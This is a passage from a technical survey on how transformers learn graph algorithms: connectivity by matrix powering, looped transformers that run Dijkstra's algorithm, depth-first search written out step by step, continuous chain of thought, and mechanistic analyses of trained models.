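The gradient analysis explains the trouble with a diameter limit of 4 better than the failure with a limit of 2. In the nonnegative model, any positive c₂₂ extends the reach to three edges, and increasing c₂₂ also helps with shorter distances. The trained models, however, could have negative weights. When the largest diameter is 2, all connected vertices are within two edges of each other, so a model can fit every training graph perfectly without connecting vertices over longer distances. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to transformers' general difficulty with generalising to greater lengths.

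The training data can include some graphs beyond capacity. When Ye and colleagues mixed some in, the one-layer model still got every pair right in the two-chain graphs as long as the C part made up more than about 90% of the weights. For a single block cI + bJ with eight vertices, a share of 90% means b is about 7% of c.

The theory doesn't account for this tolerance. In the nonnegative model, a pair counts as connected if its output is above zero, so any positive b₂₂, however small, would connect every pair in every graph. The trained model may have avoided this by using negative weights. If the cut-off were a probability of one half, the fraction m/(m + N) could also explain why a few harder graphs would do little harm. In a path of five vertices, only one of the ten pairs is beyond the reach of a one-layer model, so a few such graphs would add little to m, and the shortcut's probability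 would stay low.

### Transfer to standard transformers

The restriction also worked for the two-layer transformers that had failed at the start. Ye and colleagues trained the same architecture again on random graphs of 20 vertices, but only those with diameters of at most 9. The new models generalised to two chains of ten vertices and to two cliques. Each clique has a diameter of 1, so training on graphs with long paths had hurt performance even on a test without them.

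These models have the feed-forward layers and normalisation that the simplified ones lack, but their attention still replaces softmax with ReLU divided by the number of vertices. The experiment therefore doesn't test the remedy on softmax attention, which most language models use.

Adding layers didn't help the models trained on unrestricted graphs, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. A third layer raises the capacity to 27, and a graph with 20 vertices has a diameter of at most 19. With three layers, all the training graphs were within capacity, so distant pairs should no longer have favoured the shortcut.

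Ye and colleagues' results with a limit of 2 suggest a reason. Models seem to need some training graphs at the limit of their capacity, and a graph with 20 vertices can't contain a distance of 27. But the one-layer model with a limit of 2 still learned chains of length 2. By analogy, a three-layer model should have learned distances up to 9 if its training graphs contained enough of them. There may have been too few, because long distances are uncommon in sparse random graphs of this size. Removing graphs beyond capacity also makes distances near the limit relatively more common, and the experiments don't separate these two effects.

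### The need to know the capacity in advance

Restricting the data requires knowing the diameter of every training graph and the capacity of the model. The diameters are easy to obtain, because a breadth-first search from every vertex gives both the correct answers and the distances. The capacity is harder to determine, because the proof that it is 3^L covers only the simplified model with nonnegative weights. In the one-layer experiment, setting the diameter limit one edge too low or too high spoiled the result.

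For another architecture, one could first train on unrestricted graphs, find the distance beyond which the answers become unreliable, and then retrain only on graphs whose diameter is no greater than that distance. This would work only if the first model reached its full capacity despite the shortcut, as Ye and colleagues' models did. Tasks other than graph problems may have no obvious equivalent of diameter for sorting the training examples.

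The restriction probably also has a drawback. A model that relies entirely on matrix powering will classify two vertices as unconnected if they are farther apart than its capacity. In random graphs, the shortcut often classifies such pairs correctly, and it grows during training because it lowers the loss. A restricted model could therefore do worse on the original mixture of graphs. Ye and colleagues tested the restricted models on chains and cliques within capacity, where this drawback doesn't appear.

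## One layer applied repeatedly: programmed and learned versions

Wang and colleagues' handwritten search is close to a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times. The number of parameters then doesn't depend on the number of steps, and the model can run more loops on a harder graph without further training. Whether the extra loops help depends on the weights in the block.

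### A program for Dijkstra's algorithm

In *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024) wrote weights that run BFS, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths when edges have different lengths. It keeps a provisional distance for every vertex, repeatedly picks the unvisited vertex with the smallest distance, and checks whether going through that vertex shortens the path to each of its neighbours.

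The same weights work for graphs of different sizes. Each vertex has a token that holds only its own variables, such as its provisional distance and whether the search has visited it. Another token holds global variables, such as the current vertex. The set of visited vertices is spread over the n vertex tokens, so no single token has to be wide enough to store it. Each vertex's label is a point on a circle, which takes two numbers (a sine and a cosine) instead of the n numbers of a one-hot label.

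The graph is not in the tokens at all. Some attention heads have the adjacency matrix A built in:

output = A · (attention weights) · (values).

Suppose the current vertex is 3. The global token carries the label of vertex 3, so vertex 3 divides its attention equally between the global token and itself, while every other vertex attends only to itself. The value is 2 for the global token and 0 for all other tokens. Vertex 3 averages 2 and 0 to get 1, and the other vertices get 0. Multiplying these results by A gives the row of vertex 3, so each vertex receives the length of its edge to vertex 3, or 0 if there is none.

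One iteration of the algorithm uses a block of 17 layers. An example graph has the edges 1–3 (length 1), 1–4 (length 5), 3–4 (length 2) and 2–4 (length 1). When the search has visited only its starting point, vertex 1, the provisional distances are 0 for vertex 1, 1 for vertex 3, 5 for vertex 4 and a large placeholder for vertex 2.

| Layers | Operation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hide visited vertices behind a very large distance | Vertex 1 drops out |
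| 2–9 | Find the smallest remaining distance | Vertex 3, at distance 1 |
| 10–11 | Read its row of A and mark the non-neighbours | Edges to vertex 1 (length 1) and vertex 4 (length 2) |
| 12 | Add its distance to the edge lengths | 2 for vertex 1, 3 for vertex 4 |
| 13–14 | Keep only improvements for neighbours | 3 is less than 5, but 2 is not less than 0 |
| 15 | Update distances and previous vertices | Vertex 4 gets distance 3, through vertex 3 |
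| 16 | Mark the vertex as visited | Vertex 3 |
| 17 | Stop if all vertices are visited | Vertices 2 and 4 remain |

Finding the minimum takes most of the time, because each pass through the block examines only one more vertex. Until that search ends, a flag stops the later layers from changing anything. One iteration therefore takes about n passes, and the whole algorithm takes about n². For 15 vertices, that is 225 passes, or 3,825 layer evaluations, compared with 15 in the handwritten BFS. Attention could find the minimum in a single pass by scoring each vertex by its negative distance, although ties would need extra care.

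BFS and depth-first search use the same minimum search, but on priority numbers instead of distances. If the numbers increase with each newly discovered vertex, the oldest discovery comes first, which gives BFS, and if they decrease, the newest comes first, which gives depth-first search. A single 19-layer block can run all three algorithms, depending on the input.

### The limit from finite precision

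Although the number of weights is fixed, larger graphs require more precise numbers. If neighbouring labels are an angle δ̂ apart, the circle has room for at most 2π/δ̂ vertices. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tested their weights with an angle of 0.01, which allows up to 628 vertices.

At that spacing, a label's dot product is 1 with itself and 0.99995 with the next label. The tested version uses softmax, so it multiplies the query and key weights by ten million to separate such scores. The scores of neighbouring labels then differ by at least 500, whereas the largest gap in the trained language models discussed earlier was 32.7.

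Comparisons and branches impose further limits. The program computes "x is less than y" as

[ReLU(y − x) − ReLU(y − x − ε)] / ε,

which is 0 if y is not larger than x and 1 if it is larger by at least ε. For smaller differences, the result is a fraction. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis divide all edge lengths by the shortest one to avoid this, but two routes can be almost equally long whatever the shortest edge is.

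To choose between two non-negative numbers a and b, the program uses a switch s and a large constant Ω:

ReLU(a − sΩ) + ReLU(b − (1 − s)Ω).

This gives a if s is 0 and b if s is 1, provided neither number exceeds Ω. The longest distance can therefore be at most about Ω times the shortest edge. In BFS, Ω limits the number of vertices, because the priority numbers rise with every visit. On a graph that exceeds these limits, the program may give wrong answers or never stop.

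Within the limits, the weights gave correct results on every graph tested from CLRS, a benchmark of textbook algorithms. The test used 1,032 graphs of 16 vertices and 32 graphs of 64 vertices for each algorithm, all well below the cap of 628 vertices.

Training is unlikely to find these weights. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis started from the correct weights for the if-else step, added noise of size 10⁻⁷ and tried several optimisers, but none recovered them. Around the solution, the loss is extremely steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The ratio of these curvatures exceeds 10¹⁶ once Ω passes 50, and the tested program uses an Ω of 100,000. Weights this close to the solution may still give good outputs, so the experiment is stronger evidence about recovering particular weights than about learning the step.

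*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains small networks directly on an algorithm's local instructions. It proves that a graph neural network trained this way can learn to execute BFS, depth-first search and the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm exactly. But the training data then contains the steps that a model trained only on answers would have to discover. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suspect that trained models which generalise well use algorithms without branches, such as matrix powering.

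### What training selects for a repeated step

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang and colleagues analyse a loop that learns connectivity by matrix powering. Its input is a matrix P that describes one step of a random walk:

P = I − (D − A) / (2d),

where A is the adjacency matrix without loops, D has each vertex's number of neighbours on its diagonal, and d is the largest such number (or 1 if there are no edges). On the path 1–2–3, a walker at vertex 1 stays there with probability ¾ and moves to vertex 2 with probability ¼. Higher powers of P describe longer walks. Eventually the walker is equally likely to be anywhere in its component, and this is the training target: 1 divided by the component's size for connected pairs and 0 for unconnected ones.

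The model starts with H₀ = P and repeats the update

Hₜ₊₁ = normalise(Hₜ W Hₜᵀ Hₜ V).

W and V are the trained weights, each an n × n matrix, and "normalise" rescales every row to sum to 1. If W and V are both the identity matrix, each loop cubes H, so t loops raise P to the power 3ᵗ.

Training can also make use of E, the matrix with 1/n in every entry, which ignores the graph. Yang and colleagues start from weights of the form

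W = a(I − E) + bE,  V = c(I − E) + dE,

where a, b, c and d are now four positive coefficients. The E part of each matrix acts on averages over all vertices, and the I − E part acts on differences from the average. If the training distribution doesn't depend on vertex names, gradient descent on the average loss keeps this form. Only one combination of the coefficients then affects the output:

γ = ac / (bd).

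After t loops, the output is

Hₜ = wₜ · P^(3ᵗ) + (1 − wₜ) · E, with wₜ = γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2).

The weight wₜ is the share of the output that comes from the graph. Each loop cubes the previous weight and multiplies the result by γ, so the exponent of γ is 1, 4, 13 and 40 after one, two, three and four loops.

Suppose training uses K loops, and write w for the weight at that point. The average loss is

½ [κ(1 − w)² + δw²].

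As before, κ is the average number of components beyond the first, and δ is the average squared error that the matrix power alone would leave, here after K loops. The first term penalises the model for blurring the differences between components, and the second for relying on walks that have not yet spread evenly. The loss is lowest at w = κ/(κ + δ), which corresponds to

γ* = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3ᴷ − 1)).

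The ideal rule has γ = 1, because the graph then keeps its full weight however often the loop runs. Training selects this rule only if δ is zero, which requires training graphs containing only isolated vertices and isolated edges. With any other training graphs, some error remains after K loops and γ* is below 1. In several experiments, Yang and colleagues initialized both matrices to the identity, so the model began with the ideal rule. It then moved away from that rule because a slightly smaller γ gave a lower loss at the training depth.

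For example, if K is 2 and δ/κ is 0.5, then γ* is 1.5^(−1/4), or about 0.904. The weight on graph structure is about 0.67 after two loops, 0.27 after three and 0.02 after four. A weight of 0.67 is the best compromise at two loops, but the loss did not cover later loops.

### A window of useful depths

To decide whether vertices i and j are connected, the model computes

Hᵢⱼ / √(Hᵢᵢ Hⱼⱼ)

and answers yes if this score is above ½. With too few loops, the random walk has not spread far enough and distant connected pairs score too low. With too many, E dominates and every pair scores close to 1.

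Once the walk has spread evenly in a graph with c components of equal size, unconnected pairs score

(1 − w) / (1 − w + cw).

In the worked example with two components, this value is 0.58 after three loops, so the model makes false connections. With eight components, it is 0.25 after three loops and 0.88 after four. The same weights can therefore run for more loops on some graphs than on others before they make false connections.

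Yang and colleagues prove that all answers are correct if the number of loops T satisfies

log₃[ln(3s) / ln(1/ρ)] < T < log₃[1 + (3ᴷ − 1) · ln(1 + n/s) / ln(1 + δ/κ)],

where s is the size of the largest component. ρ is the largest eigenvalue of P below 1, and it is closer to 1 when the walk spreads more slowly. The lower limit depends only on the test graph, while the upper one also depends on training. If the test graph is connected, there is no upper limit, since no false connection is possible.

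In one experiment, they trained with three loops on graphs made of eight separate 4-vertex paths, then tested on two separate 16-vertex paths. The model got every pair right with six loops, and failed with too few or too many. Here δ/κ is about 0.0002 and γ* about 0.99998, and the formulas give these scores:

| Loops | Two ends of the same path | Vertices in different paths |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
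| 5 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The model should therefore work with five to ten loops. The theorem guarantees six to ten.

Three loops reach 27 edges, more than the 15 edges of a 16-vertex path. The model needs more loops because the score depends on how evenly the walk has spread, and the number of steps needed to spread evenly grows roughly with the square of the path's length. Long paths therefore need about twice as many loops as reaching the far end requires. Counting every positive entry as a connection, as Ye and colleagues' theory does, would not work here because E makes all entries positive.

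The training and test graphs all had 32 vertices, so the test shows generalisation to longer paths but not to larger graphs. The n × n weight matrices would be the wrong size for a larger graph. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's program does not have this restriction.

The same window appears with random graphs. Yang and colleagues trained models with two, three or four loops on 8,192 sparse graphs of 128 vertices, then tested them on graphs of the same and higher densities. As the number of test loops increased, accuracy rose and then fell. Models trained with more loops worked over a wider range.

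The number of training loops has to suit the difficulty of the training graphs. In graphs of 8,192 vertices, a model trained on 13-vertex paths solved paths of up to 18 vertices if it had trained with three loops, 56 with four and 1,000 with five. With six, it solved all lengths up to 4,096, the longest tested. Keeping five training loops and making the training paths longer had the opposite effect:

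| Vertices in each training path | Longest path solved after training with 5 loops |
|---|---|
| 13 | 1,000 |
| 21 | 96 |
| 34 | 56 |
| 56 | 31 |
| 93 | 32 |

The models trained on the longest paths could not solve even paths of that length. These figures are best cases, because Yang and colleagues used the test results to choose the number of loops at test time. The pattern still fits the finding that models learn a shortcut when trained on graphs beyond their capacity.

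Adding loops can also make training fail. From a starting γ of about 0.957, the initial weight on the graph is 0.17 with four loops but about 10⁻⁷ with six, so the gradient almost vanishes with six. Ordinary gradient descent converged with up to four loops and got stuck with six or eight. Adam, with a larger training budget, succeeded with six but failed with eight. Starting γ at 0.999 solved the problem, although weights with that γ already work well on many graphs without training.

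The exact formula for γ* depends on a very simplified model with linear attention (no softmax), no feed-forward part and no residual connection. The theory also assumes unlimited data and a symmetric initialization, and the model receives P instead of learning to compute it.

### What loops learn in more ordinary transformers

Softmax models with feed-forward parts have learned a simpler task, following a path in which every vertex has one successor. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave models the edges of a 16-vertex cycle in random order and asked which vertex lies a given number of steps, up to 15, from a starting vertex. A block of four layers looped eight times learned the task in all five runs. An ordinary 32-layer model, with eight times as many parameters, failed in all five runs at the same learning rate but succeeded in four of five at a lower one. Looping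 made training less sensitive to the learning rate but was not essential for learning the task. Neither model learned the whole task on 32-vertex cycles.

The looped models usually took about one step along the cycle per loop, although the training loss didn't include the vertices in between. When they had fewer loops than steps, they fitted several steps into one loop. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that a single trained model could advance one vertex per loop on some inputs and two on others. Once it reached the answer, it stayed there when the loop kept running. The same weights can compute different steps because the block receives different vectors in each loop.

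Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found two different mechanisms for such walks. Their models received a starting entity and a list of up to 11 relations to follow, as in "the employer of the sister of X". One model ran for as many loops as the input had tokens and received the input again in each loop. It kept the current entity at the position of the answer, while its attention moved along the list by one relation per loop. The other model received the input only once and was trained with varying numbers of loops. It stored each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that led to it, so the computation moved along the list. The two models also differed in other ways, such as normalisation, so the experiment doesn't show which difference produced which mechanism.

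Both mechanisms worked somewhat beyond the training length and then broke down, and neither model reliably recovered from its errors. On inputs of 30 tokens, the first model made the correct next step only 5.5% of the time at positions 12 to 19. When Liang and colleagues replaced the vector at the answer position with the one from a 20-token version of the same input, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The model could still apply the relations, but its record of the current entity had deteriorated. In the second model, an entity could remain readable after several more loops but be almost useless for the next step.

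*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, latent overthinking, in which noisy updates overwrite correct intermediate results and can even undo a finished solution. The paper proposes residual connections designed for loops as a remedy. In Yang and colleagues' model, by contrast, extra loops do harm without any noise, because γ is below 1.

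Correct answers on longer inputs don't prove that a model computes every step. Liang and colleagues also trained models to multiply a running number by each input and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 50, the inputs 10 and then 5 always give 6, whatever the earlier value was, so a model can skip everything before them. Some models gave correct answers on long inputs although many of the intermediate values were barely detectable. The walks had no such shortcut, because each relation led different entities to different places. On the walks, the first model's intermediate entities were almost perfectly readable.

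## Search written out step by step: constructions and what training reaches

A looped transformer repeats its layers without producing output in between. A language model gets a similar effect by outputting a token, adding it to the input and running again on the longer sequence. The tokens before the answer form its chain of thought, and each one gives the model another pass through all its layers. A shallow model can therefore carry out a long search if each step is simple enough.

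Depth-first search suits this format because each step only requires writing one vertex. From the current vertex, the search moves to an unvisited child (a vertex at the end of an outgoing edge). If there is none, it returns to the parent, the vertex from which it first arrived. Ma and Sojoudi study this search in directed graphs with N vertices. It takes at most 2N − 2 moves, because there are at most N − 1 forward moves, each to a new vertex, and each is undone at most once. They ask how many layers a transformer needs to carry out the search and whether gradient descent finds the weights, and they provide computer-checked proofs of their theorems.

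### What one layer can't look up

Suppose the input lists M edges and ends with a vertex q that has exactly one outgoing edge. The model must name the vertex that edge leads to. This is the simplest forward move, but it requires two lookups because the source and target of an edge are separate tokens, and the target token does not indicate that its edge starts at q.

With a single layer, the last token therefore has to collect enough information about all the targets to recover any of them. Ma and Sojoudi make this precise with a communication problem. One person holds M bits and sends a single message to another, who must then recover one particular bit. Since the sender doesn't know which bit that is, the message needs on the order of M bits. In the graph version, the targets encode the bits, and the edge that starts at q determines which one matters. A one-layer transformer can deliver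 at most about

heads × width × precision

bits to its last token, so this product must grow in proportion to M. A dense graph has on the order of N² edges, which makes the required size N² as well.

With two layers, a size of N log N is enough. The difference is in how much information one layer must carry. Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that their two-layer model needs fewer parameters or less running time. It still has N × N blocks in its weight matrices, and it reads about N² tokens if the graph is dense.

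### A copying layer and two competing heads

The first layer copies information from each token to the next. Each position corresponds to a point on a circle, and the query rotates a token's point back by one step so that it best matches the preceding token. The layer then doubles the copied values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, which removes small leaks from other positions. Afterwards, the target token of each edge also contains the edge's source, and each written vertex also contains the vertex written before it.

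The positions are very close together on the circle. For a graph with 16 vertices and every possible edge, the sequence can have about 800 tokens, and the scores must be multiplied by roughly six million to separate neighbouring positions reliably.

The second layer has two heads and uses the attention scores directly, without a softmax. With the constants that Ma and Sojoudi choose in their deeper version, the heads work as follows:

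- The forward head adds 2 to every child of the current vertex and subtracts 2 from a vertex each time it appears in the written trace.
- The backtracking head uses only the moves into or out of the current vertex. Each adds 1 to the vertex where the move began and subtracts 1 from the vertex where it ended.

In the backtracking head, a completed trip to a child and back cancels out, so only the parent keeps a positive score. ReLU then sets negative scores to zero. The model adds the two heads' results and outputs the vertex with the highest total.

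Take four vertices with the edges 1→2, 1→3 and 3→4. The search starts at vertex 1 and has to find vertex 4, while vertex 2 is a dead end. The table gives the scores of vertices 1 to 4 before ReLU, ignoring the small errors of the copying layer:

| Written so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, 2, 2, 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 or 3 |
| 1, 2 | −2, −2, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1 |
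| 1, 2, 1 | −4, 0, 2, 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 1, 3 | −4, −2, −2, 2 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 4 |

Vertices 2 and 3 tie at the start, and the model happens to choose 2. Vertex 2 has no children, so only the backtracking head has a positive score and the search returns to vertex 1. The forward head has now cancelled vertex 2, which leaves vertex 3. In the last row both heads have a candidate, and the search moves forward because the forward score of 2 is higher than the backtracking score of 1.

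These scores do not depend on the target. The search stops when it reaches vertex 4. Removing the detour from the trace leaves the path 1–3–4, which is the shortest here, but depth-first search can also find a longer path first.

### Looking further ahead with more layers

Additional layers can check which children lead towards the target. In a model with k layers, where k is at least 3, the first layer copies the endpoints of each edge and the target. The second collects the vertices one step from each endpoint and computes the ordinary search scores. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the distance covered, and the last layer favours unvisited children from which the target is close enough. The look-ahead, counted from the current vertex, is

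L = 1 + 2^(k−3).

This gives 2 edges with three layers, 5 with five and 17 with seven. If no child qualifies, the ordinary search rule applies. The construction needs attention in both directions, which language models normally don't allow. It also needs increasing precision, because the layers keep counts of paths instead of rounding them to 0 or 1. Ma and Sojoudi's bound on the number of bits is proportional to 2^(k−3) · log N, so it doubles with every layer, as the distance does.

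The look-ahead only checks whether a child is close enough to the target, not which child is closest. Suppose the edges are u→v, v→g and u→g, the target is g, and L is 2. From u, both v and g qualify as the next vertex. If v comes first in the fixed order, the search takes two moves to reach g instead of one.

The check also does not account for which vertices the search has already visited. With edges u→v, v→u and u→g and a look-ahead of 3, v qualifies because it can reach g through u. But the search has already visited u, so v is a dead end, and the model takes three moves instead of one.

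Ma and Sojoudi also analyse a stronger rule, which chooses the child with the shortest remaining path through unvisited vertices. If n vertices are reachable and n is at least L + 2, the worst ratio of the shortest distance to the number of moves is

(L + 1) / (2n − L − 3).

On a graph with 20 vertices, a search with a look-ahead of 1 can take 36 moves to reach a target 2 edges away. With a look-ahead of 9, the worst case is 28 moves to reach a target 10 edges away. No weights are provided for this rule.

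### Training on one graph under every labelling

For the learning theorem, Ma and Sojoudi go back to a two-layer transformer. Every training graph has the same shape, a chain of three vertices leading to a hub with K children. The example trace visits each child in turn, returns to the hub after each one, and then moves back up the chain. The target is an isolated vertex, so the search never succeeds. The loss covers the 2K + 2 moves around the hub and is averaged over all ways of naming the vertices.

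As in Ye and colleagues' analysis of connectivity, this symmetry leaves only a diagonal and an off-diagonal value in each trained matrix, or eight numbers for the four matrices. With t as the step size times the number of steps, they determine the scores of the possible next vertices:

| Possible next vertex | Score by hand | Growth in training | Score after 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvisited child | 2 | 2 log t | about 22 |
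| Parent | 1 | log t | about 14 |
| Visited child | 0 | stays bounded | about 5 |
| Any other | 0 | none | 0 |

Training thus produces the same order of priority as the construction. The softmax turns these scores into weights that grow like t² for an unvisited child and like t for the parent. When there is an unvisited child, the probability of wrongly returning to the parent therefore falls like 1/t. At a dead end, the probability of going anywhere but the parent also falls like 1/t. The error for returning to the root falls slightly more slowly, like t^(−(N−1)/N), because the training moves never include that step.

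The theorem covers every directed graph with the same N vertices, including graphs with cycles, which never appear in training. It doesn't cover larger graphs, because the trained matrices have N rows and columns.

Ma and Sojoudi tested the result with 16 vertices and a hub with eight children. The test set contained 64,325 states from searches on 300 random graphs: 39,715 forward moves, 20,388 returns to a parent other than the root, and 4,222 returns to the root. After 2,000 training steps, the model's preferred move was valid in 91% of the states, and after about 400,000 it was valid in all of them.

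Almost all of this delay came from one type of state, in which the current vertex has an unvisited child and also an edge back to its parent. Both heads then add to the parent's score, the backtracking head because it is the parent and the forward head because it doesn't fully cancel the parent as a visited child. The training graph has no edges back to a parent. The other test states were correct after about 800 steps.

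### What the theorem fixes in advance

Ma and Sojoudi keep the copying layer and the value and output matrices fixed during training. These matrices already make the forward head add the targets of edges and subtract visited vertices, and make the backtracking head add the start of each move and subtract its end. A fixed readout rules out the current vertex. Training only has to find which tokens each head should attend to and how strongly, which is much less than discovering depth-first search from random weights.

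The theorem also requires training to start from small weights in the symmetric form, with the diagonal slightly larger than the other entries in two of the four matrices. If all the entries start equal, the backtracking head gives every move in the trace the same score. A parent other than the root then gains as many points from moves that leave it as it loses from moves that enter it, so its total is zero.

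ReLU has a corner at zero, so its derivative there is undefined, and common software sets it to 0. No gradient then reaches the weights that would raise the parent's score. In exact arithmetic, the backtracking head therefore never activates during training, and the forward scores grow only half as fast. The architecture, the training data and the existing solution are the same as before.

In practice, rounding errors or a random sample of labellings are enough to free the head, but the direction of training then depends on noise. Setting the derivative to 1 doesn't always help either. With 16 vertices and eight children, training went in the right direction immediately, but with two children it first went the wrong way for several hundred units of t.

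The symmetric form of the weights was less fragile during training. With random batches of 128 labellings, the matrices first moved far from this form but later returned almost exactly to it.

### Passing on a vector instead of a name

A written vertex name contains only about log N bits. A step can carry much more if the model adds its output vector to the input without first choosing a token.

The decoders in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* work this way. One of them runs Dijkstra's algorithm with two layers and one head. Each step's vector holds the provisional distances to all vertices and a record of the visited ones. The first layer looks up the edges of the current vertex and updates the distances, and the second selects the closest unvisited vertex. For n vertices, the algorithm takes n − 1 steps. With 15 vertices it needs 28 layer evaluations, compared with 3,825 for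 the looped program of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, because a single attention operation replaces their slow search for the minimum. If every edge has length 1, the algorithm becomes breadth-first search and so computes graph distances.

The paper contains no training experiments, and ordinary gradient descent couldn't train these weights directly, because the attention selects only the highest-scoring token.

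Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, use softmax attention and both construct and train a model that passes on vectors. The method is called continuous chain of thought. Their task gives a starting vertex and two candidates, exactly one of which is reachable, and the model has to say which. In the construction, the vector after c steps is

(1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c,

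where V_c is the set of vertices within c steps of the start and u_v is the embedding of v. All the branches of the search are present in one vector.

The first layer again copies the source and target of each edge into one token. In the second layer, the current vector attends to all edges whose source it contains and adds their targets. The feed-forward part then removes small leaks and gives the remaining vertices equal weight. In the four-vertex example, the first vector contains vertices 1, 2 and 3, and the second contains all four. The search reaches vertex 4 in two steps without backing out of the dead end.

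This search is the same as Wang and colleagues' handwritten search from one vertex, except that it uses a step of thought in place of each layer. The first vector to contain a vertex also gives that vertex's distance, although the final readout uses only the last vector. The number of steps is at most the graph's diameter. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the best earlier result for written tokens, which needed about n² steps, but Ma and Sojoudi's search has since reduced that to 2n − 2.

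Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model on questions that take three or four steps to answer. It was almost always right, while a model with an ordinary chain of thought scored about 75%, or 83% with twelve layers. Guessing would score 50%. The ordinary models learned to write the correct path directly, which next-token training often fails to teach, rather than to search and back out of wrong turns. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about written depth-first search.

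The trained model partly matched the construction. When it produced the first vector, edges from vertices it had already reached received an average attention score of 2.12, and other edges received 0.04. By the fourth step, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while edges on the solution path received 2.23. So the model kept several branches but gave increasing weight to the most promising one, whereas the construction weights them all equally.

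### Why several branches survive training

The training examples show only one correct path, so it isn't obvious why the model should keep the others. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a single number μ, which measures how strongly the current vector attends to edges that start at vertices it contains. Under their assumptions, training changes μ at a rate proportional to

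d* − F(μ).

Here d* is the number of edges from already reached vertices into the next vertex of the example path. F(μ) is the average of this number over all vertices, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. F(μ) increases with μ because a vertex with more incoming edges gets a larger share of the attention.

Suppose one possible next vertex has two such edges and another has one. If μ were very large, the model would almost always choose the first. When the example path goes through the second, d* is 1 and F(μ) is close to 2, so training reduces μ again. μ settles at a finite value, where both vertices keep a noticeable weight.

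μ grows without limit under a loss that accepts any reachable vertex, even though such a loss might seem better suited to breadth-first search. The model can satisfy this loss by putting all its probability on one reachable vertex, since the loss doesn't penalize it for giving the others none.

The proof assumes that the copying layer already works, that all earlier vectors are correct and that attention is linear. In an experiment with a full two-layer transformer and randomly renamed vertices, the model answered 96.2% of the test questions correctly. Its preference for edges at the search frontier levelled off while it was learning the first vector, which Zhu and colleagues take as support for the theorem. But the theorem seems to predict slow, unlimited growth when every vertex one step from the start has exactly one incoming edge from the reached set, as is the case here, so the plateau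 may have another cause. After training with at most two vectors, the model still preferred frontier edges on its third and fourth.

### Search from reward alone

The models so far learned from examples of searches or paths. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer rewarded only for a correct final answer can still learn to write out a graph traversal step by step, given the right training data. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim et al. (2026) trained transformers from scratch to approximate several strategies for searching unknown trees, and found that they generalised somewhat to deeper trees.

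*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a transformer can learn the parts of depth-first search from reward. The model moves through a hidden tree in which every vertex has either k children or none. It observes only its current vertex and whether that vertex is an inner vertex, a wrong leaf or the goal, and it receives a reward only for reaching the goal.

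One head finds the actions already tried at the current vertex and lowers their scores. The other favours going up at a wrong leaf and discourages it at an inner vertex. Once the model has tried all the children of an inner vertex, the first head has lowered the scores of all the downward actions enough that going up scores highest, despite the second head. Each token already contains a complete move, so this model doesn't need a copying layer.

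Training starts from zero weights, on trees of depth 1. The model learns to leave wrong leaves and avoid repeated actions, but on trees of depth l its success rate is on the order of 1/k^(l−1). Depth-1 trees never require it to leave an exhausted inner vertex, so on deeper trees it succeeds only if it happens to choose the right branches. In the second stage, Yang and colleagues freeze three of the four matrices and train only the one that penalises tried actions, on trees of depth 2. They prove that, with long enough training, the model then succeeds with high probability on deeper trees, up to any chosen maximum depth. In an experiment with three children per vertex, they trained for 1,000 iterations on depth 1 and 49,600 on depth 2, and tested up to depth 4.

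The environment makes this easier than searching a general graph. Repeating an action at a vertex ends the episode without a reward, which discourages retrying a failed branch. A tree also has no cycles, so the model only has to remember what it tried at each vertex. In Ma and Sojoudi's directed graphs, an untried edge can lead to a vertex the search has already visited by another route.

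## Algorithms recovered from trained transformers

Wang and colleagues could not work out how their trained shortest-path model found its answers. Other researchers have had more success with shallower models, most of them with one attention head per layer. Some of these models use algorithms closely related to the handwritten search, while others seem not to search at all.

### What counts as evidence

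A model's answers can rule out some of the methods it might be using, but different methods can have the same limit, such as the 9-edge limit of Ye and colleagues' two-layer models.

Looking inside the model gives more specific evidence. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as the two ends of an edge, from a token's vector. If it succeeds, the vector contains the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can use an intervention such as activation patching, in which they replace part of the model's internal state with the state from another input and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

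Every trained model needs to be inspected to check that it learned the expected algorithm, even if an earlier model passed the same check. In *Training a transformer to compose one step per layer*, the random seed affected whether a model learned that algorithm, and only inspection could show whether it had.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters on random binary trees of 16 vertices. The input lists the tree's edges, a goal leaf and the root, and the model has to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. To choose the correct branch at the root, the model must do most of the search before it writes anything.

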